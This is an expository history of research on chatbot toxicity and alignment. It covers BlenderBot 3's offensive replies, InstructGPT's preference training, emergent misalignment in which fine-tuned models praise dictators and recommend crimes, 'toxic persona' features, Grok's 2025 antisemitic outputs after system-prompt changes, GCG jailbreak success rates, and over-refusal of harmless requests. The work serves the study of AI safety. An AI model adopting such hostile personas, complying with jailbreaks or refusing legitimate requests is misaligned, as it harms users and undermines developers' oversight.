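Bloomberg found that BlenderBot 3's answers differed from one conversation to the next, and only some of its remarks about Trump were supportive. A report in The Jewish Star on an August 11 test described the answers as contradictory and often incomprehensible. The bot also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative", and told a Vice reporter that its life had been much better since it deleted its Facebook account.

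### Which layer failed

Shuster and colleagues describe a system in which a classifier checked each reply before the user saw it and any flagged reply was replaced with a change of subject. If the system worked that way, the classifier failed in every one of these cases. This is unsurprising, because it was trained to find offensive messages, and a sentence about who won an election is not offensive in the usual sense. The remark about wealthy Jews is closer to what it should have caught, but it also contains no slur or threat and is phrased like a statistic.

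Users could click on any message to see whether the bot had searched the web and which passage it had used. The quoted replies don't include those details, so the following account of where they came from is inference.

Old text is enough to explain the claim that Trump was still president. Much of OPT's training material dated from before January 2021, when he was in office. The bot was supposed to compensate by searching the web, but it may not have searched, or it may have found an old page. The claim that Trump had won in 2020 must have had another source, such as posts in the training text, a page that disputed the result, or a user who suggested it. The bot's contradictory answers are consistent with all three, since it chose its words partly at random.

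The antisemitic replies could have come from forum posts or from a retrieved page. If Horwitz's fresh conversation included one of them, notes from earlier chats did not cause it, though a leading question in that conversation could have. The remark about deleting Facebook most likely came from training text, since the bot never had an account and many people have written the same thing about themselves.

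BlenderBot 3 may plausibly have been agreeing with the user in several cases, but this has not been proven in any of them. Earlier versions of BlenderBot often went along with what people said, and 6,000 examples of accepting criticism would have done little to teach BlenderBot 3 to disagree.

Hostile users could not have taught BlenderBot 3 what it told other people, because Meta saved conversations for later training but did not update the model as people used it. Bloomberg nonetheless compared the bot to Tay and described chatbots as software that learns from its interactions with the public.

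### Meta's defence and the low average

In an August 8 response, Joelle Pineau, who led fundamental AI research at Meta, called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that public demonstrations were necessary for building robust systems (Meta AI, 2022). Users had accepted that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements and had agreed not to provoke it deliberately. By then Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 bot messages as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical or incorrect and 1% as off topic. In an earlier sample of 9,197 messages from the large model, Shuster and colleagues had counted 0.16% as rude or inappropriate.

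Those low rates are compatible with the screenshots, because a journalist needs only one inappropriate message for a screenshot. The public had already flagged about 286 such messages, which was 0.11% of the total, or roughly one for every 245 conversations.

A chatbot's failure rate on a particular subject can also be much higher than its average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of messages concern elections or Jews, and that the bot answers 10% of those with a conspiracy theory. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall failure rate is 0.1%, but anyone who raises these subjects ten times should expect about one bad answer. Similarly, in BlenderBot 3's own tests, 1.1% of raw replies to safe messages were flagged, compared with 27.8% of those to unsafe messages meant to trick a classifier.

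Flags are a poor measure of conspiracy theories. Only a quarter of participants gave feedback, and a user who believes Trump won the 2020 election has no reason to flag a reply that agrees. Users who did object might have chosen "incorrect" rather than "inappropriate", and the "incorrect" category also includes muddled replies about films or pets. Meta's figures are fair evidence that ordinary users seldom complained of abuse, but they are weak evidence of how often the bot endorsed a conspiracy theory when the subject came up.

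Meta later released the data, as it had promised. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* reports more than 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to their release, and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. Researchers could use the data to count conspiratorial answers by subject, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the answers were true.

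## Training the assistant after pretraining, and how the old behaviour returns, 2022 to 2026

BlenderBot 3 had a separate remedy for each kind of failure. Five months before its release, OpenAI had published a more general method, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Later experiments showed that such training can leave in place much of what a model learned from web text, and that a little further training or a change of instructions can bring hostile answers back.

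### Learning from examples and comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. They turned the base model into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
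3. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to raise the reward model's scores.

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(score of better answer − score of worse answer)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability. If the better answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only differences between scores matter, so the reward model learns what contractors prefer and has no separate measure of truth or politeness.

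The third step also penalises the model when its probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without this penalty, it could drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The dialogue methods of 2019 to 2022 needed a new dataset for each failure, such as ignoring a complaint. A contractor who ranks answers can instead mark down any failure, including a polite falsehood, without writing a better answer. The training also carried over to requests it barely covered. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

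Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3's answers 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, though GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI did not publish the details of ChatGPT's training, but *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the method was similar to InstructGPT's.

### What InstructGPT changed

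The reduction in toxicity was much smaller than the gain in popularity, and it depended on the instructions given to the models. Ouyang and colleagues had both models continue openings from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen evenly across the toxicity scale. They scored the continuations with Perspective, and contractors rated those written with an instruction to be respectful and those written with no instruction.

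| Instruction given with the opening | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | About the same |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

Training made InstructGPT better at following instructions, but it could still write abuse. During training, the researchers had chosen to prioritize helpfulness to the user even when a request was potentially harmful. They left refusals to later work, and OpenAI trained later models such as GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests.

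A version that had gone through only the first step was the least toxic. Contractors also liked its continuations least and rated them worst at following on from the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken text, so its toxicity may have been low for the same reason as in the earlier bots that changed the subject.

In their summary, the researchers reported that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In their detailed results, they described the improvement as small but significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When instructed to answer "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers.

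InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, such as that the sock helps the brain leave its meditative state, but added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to having few training prompts with false premises. The same weakness can affect answers to loaded questions such as "Who really caused 9/11?"

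### What preference training leaves in the model

When a model's toxicity drops, it may have lost the ability to write toxic text or may just use that ability less. To find out which, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of GPT2-medium, one of the smaller versions of GPT-2, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*.

Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 components that can add a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Each vector makes some words more likely and others less so. How strongly a component responds depends on how well the current state matches a second vector, its key:

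contribution = σ(state · key) × vector

Here σ is a function that keeps most components nearly inactive at any moment. To find the components that promote abuse, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states as it processed comments that Jigsaw had labelled for toxicity. They then picked the vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. One mostly promoted obscenities, while another promoted words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the obscenity vector from the model's last layer cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that this vector helped cause the toxic text.

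The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair had an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and a toxic one that the researchers had produced by steering GPT-2. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

where P is the trained model's probability for the preferred text divided by the original model's, and N is the same ratio for the rejected text. In this formula σ is again the function that produces a probability, and β is a constant. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred text relatively more likely than it was before.

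After the model had trained on about 6,000 pairs, its average toxicity score fell to 0.208 on 1,199 openings known to draw extremely toxic text from language models. It became only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

The toxic components had hardly changed and still promoted the same words. They were triggered less often because many tiny changes in earlier layers moved the internal state away from the region that triggered them. When the researchers made a few of these components easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original level.

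Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because DPO, like InstructGPT's training, discourages large departures from the original model. They used a small model that had never been an assistant and trained it on one narrow kind of pair. Longer post-training on varied data might make larger changes to the components that produce toxic text. Still, the experiment shows that toxicity can fall sharply while almost everything that produced it remains in the model.

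### Emergent misalignment

Further fine-tuning can also make an assistant hostile on subjects that the new data never mention. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

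*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, after training on flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Training on secure code did not produce the effect either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The harm therefore came more from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it than from the code itself.

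*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, which also scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA after training on insecure code. But the effect was uncommon across four other model families, whose models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found emergent misalignment in all four models they trained on insecure code. Average alignment scores fell from 93 out of 100 to 42 for GPT-4.1 and to 68 for GPT-4o. Two large Qwen models' scores also fell, though part of their decline also appeared after training on secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* counted an effect as consistent only if it was significant in two separate training runs, and this stricter standard may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

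Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on incorrect advice, as well as on code, can make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one of eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice.

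In training sets that mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, while insecure code had to make up 75%. Fine-tuning on bad advice had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so refusal training neither caused nor prevented the problem.

### The "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues use the characters found in pretraining text to explain why fine-tuning on bad advice leads to general hostility. To predict web pages and novels well, a base model must be able to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and cynics. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, which can include the model's tendency to write as a villain. A model that writes as a villain also gives a villain's opinions on other subjects, such as dictators and crime.

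To test the idea, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate directions, called features, that tend to correspond to recognisable patterns. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They then compared the model's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, took 1,000 features that had become more active, and steered the model with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

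The researchers named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In text from WebText, OpenAI's collection of Reddit-linked pages, the feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. Abuse and falsehood thus appear to be partly separate inside the model as well as in its answers. A developer who monitored only the toxic persona feature might miss a model that had started to give false answers in a mild tone.

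The feature can nevertheless serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers on the standard test at that level.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the change quickly. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 120 to 200 examples (the paper's counts differ), almost none of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

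This repair was less complete than those figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level at the end of the retraining, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests, though it still appears on prompts that resemble the harmful training data. A developer who retrains a hostile chatbot should therefore test it on such prompts too.

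### Whether the persona comes from web text

If a toxic persona already exists before harmful fine-tuning, blocking it should prevent misalignment. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters that its developers had already trained as an assistant.

He ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. He repeated this in four unrelated fields, including code and sports, and found that the differences lay largely along the same few directions, which together form what he calls a persona subspace.

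With ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so the model may have stayed harmless because it learned little from the harmful examples. The experiment that added the directions avoids this problem, but its result is less surprising because Nadaf had extracted them by describing a reckless speaker. Together, the two experiments are reasonable evidence that the persona existed before the harmful training.

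Nadaf's results don't show that the behaviour came from web text, because he extracted the directions from a finished assistant, and post-training might have created or reshaped them. He also studied only one model, in which a central result from Betley and colleagues did not replicate. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material.

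In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of emergent misalignment in web documents. They fine-tuned four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, as did features that respond when users ask a model to play an unrestricted or "evil" character. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity became less active.

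Steering a single feature in Gemma 3, the largest of the four, made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning had. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Steering in the opposite direction reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 1% in some misaligned models.

The researchers then ran one million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated the harmful features. The top-ranked documents contained stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to do harm. The million documents were only a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, which the developers have not published.

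Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the content of the retrieved documents reliably made models misaligned, even models other than the one used to find the documents. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not do so reliably. The villainous subject matter was therefore not enough, and either the question-and-answer form or the way language models phrase things must also have contributed. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Wang and colleagues found something similar with ordinary human-written data, which caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

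This finding shows only that a short period of training on villain stories rarely turns an assistant into a villain. A base model is trained on such stories among billions of other pages, before it learns to be an assistant, and the persona may form then even if the stories have little effect later. There is good evidence that web text contains material matching the persona, but only indirect evidence so far that this material created it. A direct test would compare models pretrained with and without such documents.

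### Training on statements the model treats as false

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that data with no harmful content can also cause misalignment if the model already treats it as false. A developer who searched the data for harmful advice would miss this problem.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. For each subject, they sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. After training on slightly wrong mathematics answers, 4% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. In all four subjects, misalignment was greater when the original model gave the wrong answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones.

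After this training, the model wrote the wrong answers when asked but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

They tested the idea further with 12 facts from current events. For each fact, they made one dataset from instructions to assert a false version and never admit it was false, and another that described a world in which the false version was true and had consequences. Training on the fictional world produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each kind of dataset, models that still represented the true version more strongly after training were more misaligned. These are correlations, and the two kinds of dataset differed in wording as well as in how far the model came to accept them, so the explanation is plausible but not proven.

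Filters caught very little of the false-fact data. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to judge harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of datasets with openly harmful medical or financial advice. A method based on persona directions identified the false datasets as false, but it could not predict which of the two would cause more misalignment.

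The study did not cover conspiracy theories, but they fit the description of polite data that a model trained on a wide range of text probably classifies as false. If the result extends to them, training an assistant to defend one theory could also make it more hostile on other subjects.

### A new character or a blurred one

Costa and Vicente think a shift towards a darker character is only part of what harmful fine-tuning does to a model. They propose that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent, and they call this damage persona-model collapse.

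Researchers asked models to play each of 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Answers also became less stable when the same character answered the same question repeatedly. Across four models, a measure of this stability fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

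Most of the lost stability therefore occurred with any fine-tuning of this kind, whether or not it was harmful. However, every model lost more stability after training on insecure code, and a test of general knowledge found no clear decline that could explain the extra loss. In one Qwen model, the internal states for different characters also varied along fewer directions after the harmful training.

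The steering experiments support the idea of a darker character more directly, because they increase and decrease hostility. Costa and Vicente instead measured how varied and stable the answers were. They offer their account as an addition to that idea, and both could be true of the same model. A chatbot with both changes might be hostile in one conversation and reasonable in the next, so a handful of test questions could easily miss the problem.

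### Grok in 2025

A deployed assistant can also become offensive without new training. Its operator usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation, and InstructGPT's results show how much instructions can affect a model's answers. In 2025, Grok became offensive in this way in public. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI and replies to posts on his social network X.

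On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported one such reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process.

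xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. It did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, and that the company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

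On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised and said an update had introduced outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The statement, quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*, said the update was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model".

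xAI said it had run experiments on the instructions to find the lines responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

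Base models tend to match the tone of a prompt. The instruction about tone would strengthen this tendency, and Grok's input at the time included posts by extremists. xAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but it rests on the company's own account of its experiments.

Since the July 4 weekend, the published instructions had also included a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, links the antisemitic posts to this line, to Grok's training and to the material it gathers. This line is not one of the three that xAI blamed, and how much it contributed is unknown.

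xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the language model can be true only of what set off the episode. An instruction to sound human and match the tone of a post leads to praise of Hitler only if the model has learned to write it. Musk himself turned to the subject of web text on July 13, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quoted. He complained that the internet holds a mountain of left-wing nonsense, a smaller one of right-wing nonsense and little in between. Even if he were right about the proportions, they would not explain why Grok's replies changed so abruptly that week, whereas a change of instructions would.

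## Keeping toxic text in pretraining and marking it, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers recommend keeping toxic text in the pretraining corpus, or adding more of it, on the theory that a model has to recognise toxicity clearly before anyone can train it to avoid toxicity. The obvious way to stop a chatbot from learning to praise Hitler, as Grok did, is to keep such text out.

### The argument for keeping toxic text

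Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, base this argument on two earlier findings. Longpre and colleagues found that strict filtering made models worse at detecting toxic posts. Lee and colleagues found that preference training left the components that promote toxic words almost intact and only made them activate less often. Li and colleagues reason that if later training can't erase what a model has learned about toxicity, a developer may as well make that knowledge more precise, so that later training has a clear target.

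Li and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge of toxicity from its propensity, the tendency to produce it. They accept that a base model trained on more abuse will write more abuse if it is used without post-training or steering. They claim only that the model will be less toxic after the developer has post-trained or steered it.

### Marks for good and bad text

In 2023, researchers tried a milder form of the idea, in which they left the toxic text where it was and marked it. CTRL had already learned from texts that carried a label for their source. Korbak and colleagues, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, instead marked text according to a score for how well it matched human preferences. This adds one condition to the usual loss:

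loss = −Σ log p(next token | mark, preceding text)

The model still learns to predict toxic text, but it learns to associate that text with the bad mark. When the finished model generates text, the developer supplies the good mark. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report that models trained this way had lower toxicity scores than fine-tuned ones. Those models had only about 100 million parameters, fewer than most of the models in this history.

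In *Adding Instructions During Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective's toxicity scores to mark pretraining text. One method, MEDA, put the score next to the text, as in "toxicity: 0.1". The other, INST, put a sentence before each text labeling it as toxic or non-toxic. To get a non-toxic continuation, the user starts the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post:".

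Li and colleagues tested both methods with openings from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements written by a machine. The hateful ones target 13 demographic groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average toxicity score was 41.4 for an ordinary model, 22.0 with MEDA and 19.0 with INST. The labels hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts, where the ordinary model scored 31.2, MEDA 28.3 and INST 30.1. If Li and colleagues labelled only their clean corpus, the models had seen few texts with high toxicity scores, and the comparison may understate how much labels can reduce toxicity.

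### Why a rare concept may be hard to steer

Li and colleagues' case for adding toxic text rests on how models store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, as the persona features in GPT-4o did. A model has to represent more concepts than its state has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

entanglement of i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

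where every v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them or points exactly the opposite way.

Overlap makes steering less precise. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model's state ten units away from toxicity also moves it eight units along some other concept, which may be harmless and useful. At 0.4, it would move four units along that concept.

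The researchers suspected that models represent concepts that are rare in the training text with poorly separated directions. They tested this on a tiny model with a four-dimensional internal state, which had to learn 12 patterns produced by three simple random processes. Twelve directions can't fit into four dimensions without overlap, and at least one must have an entanglement of at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. The measured average was about 0.8. When one process supplied little of the training data, its patterns were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as its share grew.

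### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of clean text from C4, roughly 20 billion tokens. They then added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules, in shares from 0% to 25%. Because the amount of clean text was constant, it can't explain any difference between the versions. They trained each version twice.

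They first checked whether the added posts had made toxicity easier to detect from the model's internal activity. They ran ToxiGen statements through the model and trained simple classifiers to recognise the toxic ones from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, the classifiers' average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers. This matters because steering acts on the heads whose classifiers are most accurate.

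The researchers then tried four ways to make the models less toxic: steering 30 heads at three strengths, instructing the models to be respectful, fine-tuning them on example conversations, and using DPO, the form of preference training that Lee and colleagues had studied. Perspective scored the models' continuations of 3,000 openings from each test. The language loss, measured on OpenWebText, shows how much each treatment damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

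| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
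| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model with 4chan text in its pretraining data was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic when both received the same treatment. This held for every treatment, even the plain instruction, which nearly halved the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts and barely changed the clean model's.

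The steering rows overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because the same setting degraded that model more. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. The 4chan model with weak steering (loss 2.65) scored much lower on ToxiGen than the clean model with medium steering (2.72), and slightly lower on RealToxicityPrompts. With heavier steering, the 4chan model kept its advantage only on ToxiGen, where it scored 8.19 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the same 4chan model scored 14.28 and the clean model 13.33. Strong steering gave the 4chan model the lowest scores in the table but nearly doubled its perplexity, from about 14 to 25.

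Li and colleagues trained the head classifiers on ToxiGen statements. If they took the steering directions from those classifiers, the directions would suit ToxiGen better than other text, which might explain why the two tests gave conflicting results.

The preference-training row is more convincing to my mind than any of the steering rows, as it were, for a developer: 

it compares the two models at almost the same loss, and preference training is already a normal part of building an assistant. The score on RealToxicityPrompts was 13.02 for the 4chan model and 29.67 for the clean one. Fine-tuning on examples, which were mostly general instructions and code, gave a much smaller gain.

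With steering, toxicity fell as 4chan's share of the pretraining data grew to 10%, then rose at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, shares of 10% and 15% gave similar results, and 20% was slightly worse. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment and call 25% exaggerated.

They also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be chance.

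It is hard to know what these results mean for a large model. The 10% version was trained on about two billion tokens of 4chan. A corpus the size of Olmo 3's, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, would contain more toxic text than that even if only 0.1% of it were toxic. If the amount of toxic text matters more than its share, large models may already have been trained on enough, and adding more would only make the base model worse.

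All the toxicity scores also come from Perspective, which would largely miss polite prejudice and any conspiracy theories the models had learned from 4chan. A model steered away from toxicity could still express both in polite language.

### Rewriting, refusing and tagging

Maini and colleagues also want a model to learn about harmful subjects, but mostly from safer versions of the harmful pages. They had a language model score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, trained a classifier on the scores, and used it with a second language model to score the rest of the corpus. They then prepared four kinds of material:

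- Rewritten pages. A language model retold pages with scores of 1 to 3 in styles such as a podcast or a lesson. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child.
- Refusals. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and explains why.
- Moral education. The same refusals became articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
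- Tags. The researchers inserted a special tag for potentially unsafe content at random points in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length.

The tags also help when the model generates text. A procedure called SafeBeam keeps several draft continuations. At each step it checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next, discards the half of the drafts where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the others. The model serves as its own toxicity classifier, which it can do only if it has learned to identify harmful text.

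Maini and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar post-training, which included refusals. Every model then refused nearly all harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can undo refusals, so the researchers next fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

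| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With tags added | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe on this test. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Xu and colleagues had argued the same about their non-sequiturs. But the filter was unusually strict, removing even pages with minimal risk, and the test measures compliance with harmful requests rather than offensive or conspiratorial replies.

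Moral education added the least, about five points by the researchers' own figures, although they credit it with the largest gain. Refusals added 8.5 points and rewriting about ten, measured from the filtered model. The tags appear to have added the most, though their measured gain probably includes the effect of SafeBeam.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tags only in fine-tuning, which left attack success at about 30%. They conclude that the model has to learn the tags during pretraining. That may be right, but the comparison model seems to have had ordinary pretraining without the rewritten pages and refusals, so the gap can't be due to the tags alone.

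A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues mention modest over-refusal in their introduction but report none in their results. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the model Maini's team released and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did. When they replaced its post-training with their own, the rate fell to 17.3% but more attacks succeeded, so some of the model's apparent safety came from refusing harmless requests.

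### When to introduce the safer material

Much of the same team then asked whether these measures have to be in place from the start. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the start. Two others began with only safe pages and received the rest later, one after 20% of training and the other after 60%. A fourth was trained only on safe pages throughout.

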